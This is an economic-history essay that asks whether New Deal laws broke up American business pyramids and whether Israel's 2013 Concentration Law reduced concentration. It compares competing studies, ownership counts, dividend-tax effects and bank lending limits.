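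| Delek | The Phoenix, an insurer | Energy and other businesses | Sold it to two private equity funds, November 2019 |
| Azrieli | Leumi Card, a credit card company | Property and other businesses | Sold it to the fund Warburg Pincus, February 2019 |
| Apax Partners | Tnuva, a food company | Psagot, an investment house | Sold it to China's Bright Food |
| Zadik Bino | Paz, an oil company | First International Bank | Sold the shares to institutions and the public, by March 2017 |
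| Wertheim | Most of its stake in Alony-Hetz, a property company | Stake in Mizrahi-Tefahot Bank | Cut its holding below 5%, November 2019 |
| Ofer | Nothing, as a family | Property and a stake in Mizrahi-Tefahot Bank | Split into two groups, November 2018 |
| Arison | Shikun & Binui, then control of Bank Hapoalim | A minority stake in the bank | Sold the builder in June 2018 and bank shares that November |

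The sale of Tnuva must have been completed in 2015, as XBMA reported in 2017. Botosh dates it to May 2019, two years after that report.

These separations took far more control away from the groups than the tier limit did, because a group could not comply by taking a company private. Only the Ofers kept both kinds of business in the family, with Liora Ofer controlling the property group and Eyal Ofer controlling the stake in the bank.

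Selling an insurer was slow because the regulator had to approve the buyer. Delek tried several times to sell The Phoenix, and IDB to sell Clal Insurance, but by late 2017 no potential buyer had met the regulator's standards. IDB eventually gave up control of Clal without selling its whole stake to a single new owner. Paz also ended up without a controlling shareholder after Bino sold his shares over several years.

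## Did the New Deal laws end American business groups?

American business groups held 55% of the country's non-financial corporate assets in 1932 and 9% in 1950. The 1935 Act and the tax on intercorporate dividends came between those years, but so did most of the Depression and a world war. To show that the laws caused the decline, researchers would have to count groups the same way before and after, and date the break-ups closely enough to match them to particular laws. They would also have to compare companies subject to a law with similar companies that were not.

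Kandel and colleagues have the most complete count of business groups and attribute the groups' decline to several New Deal laws together. Bank and Cheffins (2010) argue in *The Corporate Pyramid Fable* that there were few pyramids to break up outside the utility industry, and that the dividend tax had little effect on those that existed.

### Counting groups from 1926 to 1950

Kandel and colleagues started from the 200 largest non-financial corporations listed in Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means's 1932 book on corporate ownership. They used Moody's manuals, annual directories for investors, to find the companies each corporation controlled and the companies those controlled in turn. They also traced control upwards to an owner that nobody else controlled, either a family or a company with dispersed shareholders. They did this for six years between 1926 and 1950 and ended up with 2,743 companies.

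They counted a group wherever one ultimate owner controlled at least three public companies. A subsidiary counted as private if its parent held 95% or more of the shares, so a corporation with dozens of wholly owned subsidiaries was not a group. Raising the minimum to four public companies did not change the main results. Hamdani and colleagues reproduce the figures from the final version of the study, which appeared in 2019:

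| | 1926 | 1929 | 1932 | 1937 | 1940 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family-controlled groups | 12 | 16 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| Groups with a widely held apex firm | 9 | 13 | 13 | 14 | 18 | 13 |
| Companies in groups | 791 | 1,442 | 1,506 | 1,245 | 1,012 | 321 |
| Public companies in groups | 146 | 309 | 268 | 189 | 170 | 94 |
| Share of non-financial corporate assets | 27.5% | 40.2% | 55.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 9.3% |

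Nearly four fifths of the fall in the groups' share of assets came after 1940. The number of groups rose by three between 1937 and 1940, because seven disappeared and ten appeared, six of them spin-offs. The new count, which Morck co-authored, contradicts his earlier claim that groups all but vanished by the end of the 1930s.

The study's most serious limitation is that it has no figures for the years between 1940 and 1950. Most of the SEC's break-ups happened in those years, as did the highest rates of dividend tax, a new law on investment companies and the war. The data show that groups shrank during the decade but not in which years.

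A list of companies that were large around 1930 will tend to show some decline afterwards, because a few of them would have shrunk anyway and the list leaves out newcomers that grew later. The researchers checked lists of the largest companies from the 1940s to the 1960s and found no large newcomers missing from their own list.

Among the groups in the study that survived to 1950, the median group had a single tier of public companies below the apex. American controllers also held larger stakes than those in most pyramids abroad, on average 72% of the common shares of each public company in their groups. An owner three such links above a company would still receive 37% of its profits. However, the study leaves out preferred and non-voting shares, so it overstates how much some controllers had invested, especially in utilities.

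### How much of the decline the 1935 Act explains

Most of the companies that left American business groups between 1937 and 1950 were not on the SEC's published lists of companies that had to restructure under the 1935 Act. Kandel and colleagues compared the two groups of companies. In the final version of their study, 13% of the affiliates that were liquidated, acquired or divested were on the lists, as were 35% of the publicly traded ones. In an earlier draft, the figures were 149 of 900 affiliates and 34 of 104 publicly traded ones.

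The Act may have had more influence than these percentages indicate, because some owners gave up utilities before the SEC ordered them to. Time magazine reported that the investment house Stone & Webster gave up its utility securities soon after the Supreme Court upheld the registration rule.

The percentages also count every company equally, regardless of size. The Morgan group, the largest of all, had revenues equal to about 6.5% of American GDP in 1932, and 235 of its roughly 300 companies were utilities. Morgan, Mellon, Doherty, Stone & Webster and Williams, five of the twelve groups that disappeared in the 1940s, had many public affiliates on the SEC's lists. Measured by assets, the Act might account for much more than 13% of the decline, but the study does not give that figure.

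However, a group might have lost or sold a company on an SEC list even without the Act. The financier Victor Emanuel had already lost most of his fortune when the Act, in Time's words, "put the headstone on" his utility empire. He then moved to the Cord Corporation, an industrial group that the Act did not cover.

The number of tiers is better evidence. In groups that focused on utilities, the average fell from four in 1940 to two in 1950, the legal maximum under the study's way of counting tiers. Across all surviving groups, it fell only from 2.8 to 2.2. But Hamdani and colleagues note that only two utility groups were left by 1950, so the comparison rests on very few cases.

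The timing of the divestitures also fits. Kandel and colleagues cite two contemporary counts of divestitures under the Act, about 345 by June 1945 and 759 by the end of 1950. If the counts are comparable, more than half of the divestitures came between those dates, a period in which the Supreme Court upheld section 11. Ten registered groups operated in ten or more states in 1938, and none did in 1950.

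Most of the business groups that disappeared in the 1940s were not mainly utility groups, so the 1935 Act cannot have been the only cause.

### Whether utility investors gained

Mahoney (2012), in *The Public Utility Pyramids*, tested what investors thought of the pyramids by examining how share prices moved around events that affected the 1935 Act's chances of passing. Shares in both the subsidiaries and the holding companies at the top fell when the Act looked more likely to pass and rose when it looked less likely. If holding companies had mainly been draining their subsidiaries, the subsidiaries' shares should have risen on news in the Act's favour, because their outside shareholders would have welcomed the law. Mahoney takes this as support for the view that public shareholders benefited from having a controlling shareholder.

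The result weakens the case that the Act protected investors, but it doesn't show that the public lost. Utilities were local monopolies. If a holding company helped a utility escape state regulation or charge higher prices, the utility's shares were worth more at its customers' expense. A law that stopped this would lower share prices while doing what Congress intended. The Act also brought federal supervision and the prospect of years of litigation, which investors may have disliked more than the loss of a controlling shareholder.

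Evidence from after the break-ups is more favourable to the Act. Kandel and colleagues cite a study by Francisco Perez-Gonzalez, who found that companies performed better after the Act separated them from their groups. They ask why the groups had not already sold these companies if they were better off alone. Private benefits may have made the controllers reluctant to sell.

The two findings can both be right, because Mahoney measured what investors expected in 1935 and Perez-Gonzalez measured what happened later. Neither shows whether the end of the groups made American industry more competitive, which was Roosevelt's main concern. Kandel and colleagues left that question to future research.

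### The dividend tax in the 1930s

The dividend tax applied to far more industries than the 1935 Act, so it is the obvious candidate to explain the decline outside utilities. The tax began at around 2% of each dividend, but Morck claimed that it broke up groups within a few years. Bank and Cheffins later tested that claim.

Investors who owned 10% or more of a company registered with the SEC had to report their holdings. Bank and Cheffins used the reports from 1936 to 1938 to see what corporations with large stakes in publicly traded companies did after the tax took effect. If the tax had made pyramids unprofitable, many of these corporations should have sold their stakes. Few tried to sell, and many bought more shares.

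Bank and Cheffins also rechecked the main evidence for the opposite view, the Twentieth Century Fund's 1937 list of 30 large companies that had recently simplified their structures. Morck had treated these reorganisations as signs that pyramids were breaking up. Bank and Cheffins looked up each company in Moody's manuals, newspapers and annual reports, and found that only seven had belonged to a pyramid. None of the seven cited the dividend tax as a reason for reorganising.

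Six of the seven were utilities, and four of those cited the 1935 Act. The seventh, Atlas Corporation, had bought control of nearly 25 investment companies at depressed prices after the stock market crash and had been absorbing them since 1932.

Three companies outside pyramids did cite the dividend tax: Bethlehem Steel, Diamond Match and the chemical company Du Pont. They could avoid the tax by merging wholly owned subsidiaries into themselves, which removed legal entities without reducing what anyone controlled.

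The Temporary National Economic Committee, which Congress and the president set up in 1938 to investigate economic concentration, had already reached a similar conclusion in 1941, when it wrote that the tax's effect had been "rather negligible".

The two accounts largely agree about the 1930s. Bank and Cheffins found that corporations kept their stakes, and the later count shows as many groups in 1940 as in the early 1930s. However, the filings Bank and Cheffins used end in 1938, so they cannot show what happened when the tax rose in the 1940s.

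### The dividend tax in the 1940s

Kandel and colleagues think the tax probably mattered in the 1940s. They point out that intercorporate dividends peaked as a share of all dividends in 1935 and fell to almost nothing by the end of the 1940s, although corporate profits were by then two and a half times their 1929 level. The average stake in a public affiliate also rose, from 66% in 1940 to 75% in 1950, and surviving groups had fewer tiers. A group trying to reduce this tax would have made both changes.

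Part of the fall in dividends may reflect changes in how companies filed their taxes. The figures come from tax statistics, which don't count dividends paid between companies on the same consolidated return as income. When Congress abolished most consolidated returns in 1934, these dividends would have entered the statistics, and when it restored the returns in 1942, many would have dropped out again. The two changes could produce a peak in the mid-1930s and a fall in the 1940s even if no group had altered its structure, but they can't explain the decline that had begun before 1942.

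The larger stakes are also hard to interpret. Kandel and colleagues relate them to the tax exemption for large stakes, but a parent company that raised its stake from 66% to 75% was still below the exemption's threshold and saved no tax.

The average stake also leaves out buyouts, because the study classified an affiliate as private once its parent held 95% of it. If a group bought out an affiliate's other shareholders to escape the tax, the affiliate would drop out of the public companies rather than raise the average stake. The number of public companies in groups fell from 170 to 94 in the 1940s, but the study does not report how many left this way.

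Railroads might have provided a comparison group, because they could still file consolidated returns after 1934. Kandel and colleagues write that this effectively exempted them from the dividend tax until 1942, and that the Pennsylvania Railroad and Southern Railway groups greatly increased their stakes during the 1940s. But a consolidated return could include only subsidiaries that the parent owned almost entirely. The Pennsylvania Railroad's average stake in its public affiliates was below 50% in 1940, so dividends from most of them should have been taxable even before 1942. The end of the exemption is therefore a doubtful explanation for the larger stakes.

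Comparing countries does not help much either. Bank and Cheffins cite a study by Masulis, Pham and Zein of family groups in 45 countries, only three of which taxed intercorporate dividends. Three is too few to separate the effect of the tax from other differences between countries.

### Whether pyramids were common outside utilities

The sharper disagreement is over how many pyramids there were to begin with. Bank and Cheffins hold that Americans never used them widely outside utilities. Kandel and colleagues reply that only about a fifth of the groups in their data were utility groups, so studying utilities alone misses the rest.

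Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a business group. Bank and Cheffins looked for a company with large stakes in other publicly traded companies. By that definition, Du Pont was an ordinary parent company, because it owned its main subsidiaries outright. Kandel and colleagues started from the ultimate owner, so they counted all the public companies that the Du Pont family controlled as one group, whether the family controlled them directly or through other companies.

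The two studies also measure different things. Most American corporations belonged to none of the 26 groups, but those groups held more than half of all non-financial corporate assets. Pyramids could therefore be rare among companies and still control much of the economy's capital.

Business groups' share of assets varied widely by industry. In 1932 groups held 81% of the assets in transport and utilities, 51% in chemicals and 37% in metals, but only 7% in food and almost none in textiles. Of the roughly 1,500 companies in groups, about 560 were utilities and 650 were transport companies, mostly railroads, according to the study's industry figures.

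Bank and Cheffins are therefore right about much of manufacturing, but they give too little weight to the railroads. They themselves describe the pyramid of the Van Sweringen brothers, two Cleveland property developers who controlled eight major railroads with more than $2 billion of assets by investing less than $20 million.

The 1935 Act did not apply to railroads, which had their own regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. The Commission did not break up any of the railroad groups in the data. The 1935 Act alone could explain the disappearance of pyramids if nearly all of them were in utilities, as Bank and Cheffins claimed, but the larger count includes many groups whose disappearance the Act does not explain.

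The groups also never vanished completely. The AT&T, Pennsylvania Railroad, Du Pont and Rockefeller groups still existed in 1950. Masulis, Pham and Zein found 87 family groups in the United States in more recent data, the most of any country in their sample. But these groups included only 3% of American public companies, and families controlled fewer than 1% of public companies through a pyramid.

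### The Investment Company Act of 1940

In 1938 Roosevelt warned that investment trusts, which pool the public's money to buy shares, could centralise control over industry nearly as much as holding companies could. Congress responded with the Investment Company Act of 1940, which covers companies whose assets are mainly shares in other companies.

An investment company must disclose more than other companies and may borrow only within strict limits. It may not do business with the companies whose shares it holds, and its executives and shareholders may not take part in managing them. A family can still own an investment company but can't use it to run other businesses. Investor, the apex firm of Sweden's Wallenberg group, is the type of fund that could fall under such a law.

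The Act exempts holding companies that own more than 50% of their subsidiaries, as well as holding companies in utilities and railroads. The 50% threshold in effect sets a minimum stake but does not limit the number of tiers. A family that controls a chain of three companies through stakes of 30% receives 2.7% of the bottom company's profits. If every stake has to be 51%, the family receives 13.3% and needs much more money to control the same assets.

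Unlike the 1935 Act, the new law took full effect at once, without years of court challenges. Kandel and colleagues find it suggestive that the average stake exceeded 50% in every group that remained in 1950. They concede that if the law had been the only influence, stakes would probably have clustered just above 50%, but many were far higher.

The Act probably required little change from most existing groups, which weakens the evidence that it ended them. In 1940 the average stake was already above 50% in every group except the Pennsylvania Railroad, and the Act did not apply to railroads. Some individual stakes may have been below 50%, but no company in the sample was on the SEC's 1949 list of investment companies facing action under the Act.

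The Act may have done more to prevent new pyramids than to break up existing ones. Controlling shareholders in other countries often rely on stakes of 20% or 30%, which an American holding company could no longer use to run other businesses. Counting the groups that broke up misses this effect. No entirely new group appeared in the United States during the 1940s, but the dividend tax and the political climate could also account for that.

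### The Depression and the war

The Depression ruined some groups, including Insull's. Several railroad groups also disappeared in the 1930s, though no new law applied to them, as traffic fell and trucks took business from trains. Yet business groups' share of non-financial assets rose from 40% to 55% between 1929 and 1932, during the worst of the slump, and most of their decline came in the prosperous 1940s. The Depression probably contributed more to that decline by giving Roosevelt the votes to pass the New Deal laws.

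The war's effects are harder to separate from those of the New Deal. Congress raised the corporate tax rate to pay for the war, and the dividend tax rose with it. If the dividend tax did push groups to restructure in the 1940s, much of that pressure came from a rate increase that was not aimed at pyramids.

War production did not shrink big business. A Senate study of the war years, reported in Time, found that 2% of manufacturers employed 62% of manufacturing workers, and that corporations under five "financial interest groups" held almost a third of the country's capacity. That last figure is hard to reconcile with the 9.3% of assets that groups held in 1950. The senators may have used a looser definition of control, or much of the break-up may have come after the war. In either case, many very large companies remained as independent firms after the groups declined.

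### Antitrust, estate taxes and other laws

Antitrust suits can explain very few of the companies' exits from business groups, although enforcement increased sharply at about the same time. Kandel and colleagues found 66 federal cases in the 1930s and 640 in the 1940s, but only 15 of the 1940s cases involved companies that left groups. Only four of those 15 cases involved public companies, and two of the four were dismissed.

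The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 gave banks until 1934 to choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities. Four business groups contained affected banks. Of these, only the Kuhn-Loeb group broke up in the 1930s. The Morgan and Stone & Webster groups lasted into the 1940s, and the Harriman group survived past 1950.

Estate taxes could have forced heirs to sell companies. Congress raised the top rate through the 1930s to a record level in the early 1940s, and family groups disappeared faster than other groups. Kandel and colleagues compared when 20 family groups ended with when their controllers died, and found no clear link. Twelve had ended before the controller died. Many families had also put shares into trusts and charitable foundations, which reduced the tax.

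This test is rough because the study has data on groups only for certain years. It dates the end of the Morgan group to 1940, three years before its controller died, but 1940 is only the last year in which the group appears in the data. The group may well have broken up after his death. Families could also have sold companies to prepare for the tax.

Canada's history gives some reason to take estate taxes more seriously. Canadian business groups declined from 1910 through the 1960s without any New Deal, and they came back after the government replaced the estate tax in the 1970s with a tax that families could more easily avoid or postpone. Morck and other researchers have suggested that this change contributed to the groups' return. Kandel and colleagues leave the effect of the American estate tax unresolved.

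The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 may also have helped end the groups, by forcing companies to disclose more and giving shareholders stronger rights against insiders. If families kept groups together partly for tunneling, these laws made tunneling less rewarding. As evidence, Kandel and colleagues again cite the faster disappearance of family groups and the survival of groups with fewer tiers.

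Family groups disappeared faster, but several causes could have produced that pattern, so we can't infer from it which law was responsible. Families would also have been the first to give up their groups if they depended on dividends that the new tax reduced, or if they had to raise money for estate taxes.

Kandel and colleagues conclude in the abstract of their 2019 article that no single reform immediately broke up the groups, which dissolved while public feeling against big business persisted. This conclusion fits the slow decline but is nearly impossible to test, because most groups faced several of these pressures in the same decade. Utilities are the exception, because the SEC named the companies that had to restructure, and the surviving groups ended up with the number of tiers that the law allowed.

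## Did the 2013 law reduce concentration in Israel?

Israeli business groups declined sharply in the decade after 2008. Hamdani and colleagues counted 34 groups in 2008 and 13 at the end of 2019, and estimated that the groups' share of the stock market's value fell from over 70% in 2010 to about 30% in 2019. The Israel Securities Authority, which regulates the exchange, found a smaller fall, from 54% in 2010 to 34% in 2014, and no change between 2014 and 2017. The Knesset passed the Concentration Law in December 2013 and set its main deadlines for 2017 and 2019. On the Authority's figures, most of the decline therefore came before the law had forced any group to restructure.

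### Why the counts differ

Botosh reports a third set of figures, from Konstantin Kosenko, a Bank of Israel economist who also co-wrote the study with Hamdani.

| Count | Definition of a group | Share of market value |
|---|---|---|
| Hamdani and colleagues | At least three listed companies under one controller | Over 70% (2010), about 30% (2019) |
| Securities Authority | At least three listed companies under one controller, in at least two lines of business | 54% (2010), 34% (2014), 34% (2017) |
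| Kosenko | At least three listed companies under one controller | About 70% (2010), 23% (2015), 24% (2018) |

The Authority's definition leaves out, for example, a family with three property companies. But the counts probably differ more in what they treat as the whole market. Hamdani and colleagues exclude companies that are also listed abroad, including a few enormous ones such as the drug maker Teva. This makes the remaining companies' shares larger. If the excluded companies made up 23% of the exchange's value and belonged to no group, 54% of the whole exchange would equal 70% of the remainder (54 ÷ 77).

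Kosenko's figures may mix the two methods. He gives 24% for the end of 2018, while the study he co-wrote gives about 30% for a year later. If his 2010 figure leaves out companies listed abroad and his later figures include them, the fall from 70% to 24% is exaggerated.

The value of the whole market can also change for reasons unrelated to the groups. In 2016 the large drug companies lost about NIS 190 billion of value, more than the exchange as a whole lost. A loss like that raises the groups' share even if they haven't grown, so it is safer to compare amounts. If the Authority's percentages refer to the whole exchange, the listed value of group companies fell by about two fifths, from about NIS 459 billion in 2010 to NIS 265 billion in 2014, and was slightly higher in 2017, at NIS 274 billion (in 2018 prices).

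### How buyouts distort the figures

Adding up the market values of the companies in a pyramid counts part of their value twice. Suppose company 2 owns 51% of company 3, which is worth NIS 1 billion, and also owns other businesses worth NIS 1 billion. Company 2's shares should be worth about NIS 1.51 billion. The two companies then have a combined market value of NIS 2.51 billion, although their businesses are worth only NIS 2 billion.

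Company 2 now borrows NIS 490 million and buys out company 3's other shareholders. It owns businesses worth NIS 2 billion and owes NIS 490 million, so it is still worth NIS 1.51 billion. The group's listed value has dropped by 40%, but the group runs the same businesses.

Delistings had only a small effect on the groups' share of the stock market nationally. The companies that groups delisted while removing tiers were worth NIS 30.6 billion. Subtracting that amount from both the groups' value and the exchange's total value in 2010 would lower the groups' share from 54% to 52%. Most of the 20-point fall must have come from companies that left their groups or lost value.

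The number of groups is a less reliable measure. If a family with three listed companies buys out the other shareholders of one, it has two left and disappears from all three counts. Hamdani and colleagues don't report how many groups disappeared this way, but they report that the number of listed affiliates fell from 114 in 2012 to 72 in 2019. In 21 of the cases that the law directly affected, the business stayed in the group after a delisting or merger. These cases could account for up to half of the fall.

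A measure that includes unlisted companies shows much less change. Botosh used a business ranking of Israel's 100 leading enterprises and classified each one by type:

| Business groups' share of the 100 leading enterprises | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 23% | 22% |
| Income | 25% | 23% |
| Employees | 22% | 20% |

Botosh counted a company as part of a group even if the group had already flattened its pyramid, so these figures come closer to measuring who controls which companies. But they start in 2016, so they leave out the years when the groups' market value fell most.

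Botosh also cites a 42% drop in the value of the exchange's investment and holding companies between 2013 and 2019, while the exchange as a whole gained 16%. About a third of that drop seems to come from the delisting of two companies, Koor and J.O.E.L., whose businesses stayed in their groups.

### How much happened before the law

Some groups began to restructure soon after the drafting committee made its first proposals in October 2011. Botosh lists 50 cases in which groups changed their holdings between that month and the end of 2019, 21 of them before the law.

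But the groups were also in financial trouble. Many had borrowed heavily to buy property in the United States and Eastern Europe, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 destroyed much of its value. According to Hamdani and colleagues, some of the largest groups lobbied the government for a rescue, and it refused.

The timing of the groups' disappearance helps a little to separate the two causes. Counts by Kosenko and Hamdani, which use the same definition, show 34 groups in 2008, 32 in September 2010, 19 in December 2015, 16 at the end of 2018 and 13 a year later. Very few groups disappeared in the first two years of the crisis, and the steep fall came after the government appointed the committee in October 2010. This fits the view that groups acted in anticipation of the law, but heavily indebted companies often take several years to fail, and the main debt settlements came in the same period.

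The Authority's flat figures for 2014 to 2017 are weak evidence against the law, because they stop just before its deadlines began to take effect. Eight groups had to separate their financial from their non-financial businesses. Most finished between June 2018 and November 2019, three of them in the last month before the deadline. A financial crisis ten years earlier can't explain that timing.

Even among these eight groups, the 2013 law may not explain every sale. A 2017 banking law pushed the largest banks to give up their credit card companies, which may have contributed to Azrieli's sale of Leumi Card in 2019. Still, the separation rule had the clearest effect of any part of the 2013 law. By the end of 2019, no group controlled both a large financial business and a large nonfinancial one, and there is little reason to think that all eight would have chosen between the two without the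 law.

### What companies gave as their reasons

For the tier limit, there is more direct evidence of motive. The Securities Authority identified 76 listed companies that had to leave the lower tiers of a pyramid. By the end of 2018, 68 of them had removed a tier. The Authority read their public reports to find out why:

| Reported reason | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Financial difficulties | 31 | 46% |
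| Business strategy | 20 | 29% |
| The Concentration Law | 11 | 16% |
| Stock exchange listing requirements | 4 | 6% |
| No information | 2 | 3% |

The law plays a larger role in Botosh's own list, where 14 of the 29 changes after December 2013, or nearly half, were at companies that cited it. The Authority started its count in September 2010, before the law was passed, and assigned each company a single reason. Botosh counted the law whenever a company mentioned it, even alongside other reasons.

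Both figures could be too low. A company that removed a tier in 2012 because it expected a ban might well have described this as business strategy. Companies have some freedom in how they explain a restructuring to investors, and both counts rely on those explanations, with no estimate of what the companies would otherwise have done.

The law may have been a cause even where groups were in financial difficulty. A company can change hands in a debt settlement without its pyramid losing any tiers. IDB, the tallest pyramid, had a new controlling shareholder by 2014 but still had too many tiers. Seven of the Authority's 76 companies entered a third tier only after September 2010, so groups were still adding tiers after the crisis. Without a limit, buyers of failed groups could have kept the old pyramid or built a new one.

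Hamdani and colleagues report that by the end of 2019 no surviving group had more than two tiers, though the dispute over Gav-Yam was still unresolved. The gap between control and ownership had also narrowed. The average controlling stake had not changed, so the gap narrowed because of shorter ownership chains rather than larger investments by controllers.

### Tighter limits on bank lending

Pyramids in Israel depended on bank loans. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in April 2019 that lending to a whole group could be profitable for a bank even when the bank lost money on the holding companies at the top, because the operating companies at the bottom repaid their loans reliably. The banking supervisors found that most failed loans to large groups had gone to heavily indebted holding companies. The banks had relied partly on the controlling shareholder's reputation, which the supervisors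 called a "halo effect".

From 2011 the Bank of Israel made such lending harder. It limits what a bank may lend to one group of borrowers, and also what it may lend to all its large borrowers together. A large borrower is one that owes the bank more than 10% of the bank's capital. In 2015 the central bank changed the base for these limits from total capital to core capital, which is about 40% smaller. For a bank with NIS 40 billion of total capital and NIS 24 billion of core capital, the limits changed as follows:

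| Most the bank could lend to | Before 2011 | From 2011 | From 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of borrowers | NIS 12 billion (30%) | NIS 10 billion (25%) | NIS 6 billion (25% of core capital) |
| Its large borrowers together | NIS 54 billion (135%, six largest only) | NIS 48 billion (120%, all of them) | NIS 28.8 billion (120% of core capital) |

The maximum one bank could lend to a group had therefore halved in about four years. The supervisors also widened the definition of a group of borrowers over time. They limit loans to any single borrower to 15% of core capital. Pension funds and insurers have separate limits.

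Bank lending to large groups fell sharply. In 2008 the 20 largest groups of borrowers owed the banks NIS 209 billion, or 54.6% of all bank credit to business. Their debt fell to NIS 171 billion (45.6%) by 2013 and NIS 124 billion (30.4%) by 2017. The largest annual drop, NIS 27 billion, came in 2016, just after the second tightening of the lending rules and in a year without a Concentration Law deadline. This suggests that the lending rules were the more immediate cause.

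Debt at the heavily indebted holding companies of these 20 groups fell from NIS 37 billion in 2012 to NIS 29 billion in 2013, and then slowly to NIS 22 billion by September 2016. Botosh suggests that the Concentration Law may have contributed. However, the steepest drop came in the year before the law took effect, when some of these companies were failing, so part of that drop may be debt that the banks wrote off.

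Hamdani and colleagues write that the law imposed strict limits on lending to business groups, but officials had not used its two sections on credit. The limits that applied came from the banking supervisors and other financial regulators.

The bank loan figures also exaggerate the fall in the groups' borrowing, because the groups had other sources of credit. Lending to business by pension funds, insurers and similar institutions rose from NIS 143 billion in 2013 to NIS 204 billion in 2019. According to the Securities Authority, the groups' share of the exchange's corporate bonds fell from 68% in 2010 to 55% in 2017, but the bond market grew so much that the value of their bonds rose slightly, from about NIS 171 billion to NIS 182 billion.

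Between 2011 and 2018, bank lending to small businesses rose by 55% and to medium-sized ones by 31%, while lending to large ones fell by 8%. These percentages are approximate because the banks changed how they classified businesses by size in 2016. A bank rule unrelated to business groups may explain the shift. Banks must hold NIS 9 of capital for every NIS 100 they lend to a large company, but only NIS 6.75 for a small one, which makes small loans more profitable.

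Tighter lending probably explains much of the fall in aggregate concentration, and the tier limit much of the shortening of ownership chains. A controller with money could comply with the tier limit by buying out shareholders and keep control of the same businesses. Controllers who could no longer borrow, however, had to sell companies or surrender them to creditors, which removed those companies from the group. Most of the groups that sold companies after 2013 were in financial trouble.

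### Who owns the companies now

Shmuel Hauser, who chaired the Securities Authority when the law was new, said the law's success should be judged by how widely shares were spread among the public, not necessarily by whether there were fewer pyramids, according to The Jerusalem Post's *SEC Chairman Anti concentration law should spread corporate ownership among public*.

By one measure, concentration fell. The share of listed companies with no controlling shareholder rose from 11% at the end of 2010 to 20% at the end of 2018. Reichman University's Fair Value Forum (2021), a discussion group on company valuation, reports in *חומר רקע למפגש אפריל 2021* that the number of such companies grew by about half in the six years after 2013, and that they came to make up 38% of the market's value. It attributes the growth to the Concentration Law, debt settlements and changes in financial regulation.

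Outside investors' share of stock also rose after the law, but more slowly than before it. In the 20 largest companies apart from Teva, outside investors held 47.6% of the shares in 2010, 61.7% in 2013 and 73.5% in 2019. Their share rose by almost five percentage points a year before the law and about two a year after it.

Most of these outside investors are not households buying shares directly. The Bank of Israel divides the traded shares among foreign investors, institutions that manage long-term savings, and the rest of the public. The institutions' share rose from 15.3% in 2013 to 22.7% in 2019. The public's direct share fell from 69.9% to 59.9%, although Botosh mentions an increase in direct public holdings as a possible sign of trust in the market. Under Hauser's test, the result depends on whether workers count as owners of the shares in their pension funds.

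Some evidence suggests that control has become less valuable. The drafting committee had found that controllers in Israel took large private benefits by international standards, according to the OECD. These benefits can be estimated from how much more a buyer pays for a controlling stake than for ordinary shares. In *שווייה של שליטה בחברה ציבורית*, Blum, Hannes, Yosef and colleagues examined about 60 sales of controlling stakes from 2001 to 2019. The average value of control was about two thirds lower than in studies of earlier years, and they conclude that Israel no longer stands out badly. But their study covers two decades of changes in company law, and only the last six years came after the Concentration Law.

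Some feared that the law would lead to buyouts that emptied the stock exchange. The number of listed companies fell from 508 in 2013 to 448 in 2018, but more slowly than in the previous four years, when the exchange lost 96. Daily trading, which had been falling, rose by 19% in the five years after 2013.

### The growth of institutional investors

The law required a team to review the separation of finance from industry, and the team met in December 2020, a year late. Its main worry had shifted from family groups to the institutions that manage the public's pensions and insurance (Reichman University, 2022, *חומר רקע למפגש דצמבר 2022*).

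At the end of 2021, 49 institutions managed NIS 2.8 trillion, and eight of them managed more than 80% of it. The team worried that institutions of this size could sway votes at shareholder meetings, influence the choice of outside directors without much transparency and press companies to pay excessive dividends. It also feared that shares would become harder to trade. The Securities Authority had found that shares traded more thinly when pension funds and insurers held more of them.

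The Capital Market Authority, which supervises these institutions, dissented, arguing that they compete for savers on fees and returns and that savers can switch easily. Fees had fallen, more people were switching, and competition in each type of savings had spread from the three largest companies to between five and ten. In the Authority's view, this could not have happened in a market without competition.

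Hamdani and colleagues are also less worried. Israeli law limits how much of a company a financial institution may own, and they find that institutions did not come to dominate the companies that left groups. This finding doesn't contradict the review team, which was concerned about the institutions' combined weight across the whole market. For example, eight managers with 5% each would together hold 40% of a company's votes. If the company had no controlling shareholder and many small investors didn't vote, the eight could decide the outcome by voting the same way.

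It is uncertain whether institutional investors act as a bloc. The Reichman summary describes research on whether companies compete less when the same investors own shares in them. A study of air fares by Azar, Schmalz and Tecu supports this idea, but three later studies found no such effect. A more ordinary problem is that an institution with a small stake has little reason to supervise managers closely, since it would pay the full cost but share the benefit with every other shareholder.

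The 2013 law did not create this concentration of savings. Laws passed in 2005 had already moved much of the public's savings out of the banks' control, and Israel later made pensions compulsory for employees, which guaranteed the institutions growing contributions. The 2013 law added to their influence mainly by increasing the number of companies without a controlling shareholder in which they could invest. Unlike a family at the top of a pyramid, the institutions have a legal duty to the people whose savings they manage, but both vote shares bought with other people's money.

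### Competition, prices and investment

Cutting the cost of living was one of the main reasons the public supported the law, but the counts of groups and tiers do not measure prices. Hamdani and colleagues expect the law to help competition somewhat, because the surviving groups are smaller and compete with each other in fewer markets, which gives them fewer opportunities to retaliate. They infer this from the groups' size and do not test it with price data.

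Kosenko has developed a measure of aggregate concentration that gets closer to the question. It combines three things:

- How concentrated each industry is. The usual index adds up the squares of the companies' market shares, so an industry divided 60%, 20% and 20% scores 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44.
- How central the industry is, meaning how much other industries depend on what it produces.
- How many different industries each large firm or group operates in.

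Under this approach, electricity, water, oil refining and petrochemicals stood out as both central and highly concentrated. The average industry's score was low, at about 0.12, but the large groups were active in 20 industries in 2013.

The measure also helps explain why the law might change ownership without changing prices. If a group sells its mobile operator to an outsider, the group is active in one fewer industry, so aggregate concentration falls. But the operator's share of the mobile market stays the same, and so does the industry's score. Consumers gain only if the new owner competes harder than the old one. Kosenko's results use 2013 data, so they provide a baseline for judging the law's effect but don't measure it.

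The effect on investment is just as unclear. Hamdani and colleagues report that, before the law, companies in groups grew more slowly, earned less and spent less on research than independent ones. Perez-Gonzalez tested whether companies in the United States improved after leaving their groups, but neither Hamdani and colleagues nor Botosh did this for Israel. Botosh lacked the necessary data on private companies, employment and lending within groups, and the tax authority had not answered a request for figures on how much tax groups paid before and after the law. Researchers at the Bank of Israel were working on a fuller study at the time, in February 2020.

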